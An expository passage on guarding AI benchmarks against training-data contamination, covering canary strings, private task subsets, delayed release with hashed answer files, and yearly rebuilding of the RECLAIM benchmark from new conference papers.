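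A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark builders place in their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one in every task. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop the pages that contain it. Testers can check whether a model reproduces it, which would suggest that the model trained on the benchmark. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and act on them. They don't stop a developer who wants to train on the answers. Someone who copies a question to a forum will probably leave out the string, so its absence doesn't prove that a page is clean. Builders would also have to put the string in every published trace, because traces can contain the answers.

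A private subset keeps agents from finding answers by search or learning them in training, as long as the tasks stay private. But each run on a hosted model sends the task to the company that runs the model, so the builder needs that company to agree not to keep the task for training. *DiscoverPhysics* publishes some tasks and withholds others, which at least lets outsiders inspect examples.

With delayed release, as in CASP, outsiders can eventually check everything. A benchmark like RECLAIM could publish the papers and targets immediately and hold back the configurations and transcripts until it retires the tasks. To show that nobody changed the answers in the meantime, the builder could publish a hash of the answer file at the start. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could recover a short answer such as 137 by hashing every plausible number.

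Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that they can rebuild it each year from new conference papers. A language model does most of the selection. It classified 1,000 papers for the first edition, people checked a pool of 200, and 100 became tasks. However, a model may already have seen a new conference paper in training. All 100 come from a 2025 conference, but at least one had been online as a preprint since March 2023. A builder who wants papers newer than a model's training data should therefore select them by the date they first appeared.

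Rebuilding also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may only mean that this year's papers were easier. The builder can partly correct for this by running a few agents on both editions before releasing the old one in full.
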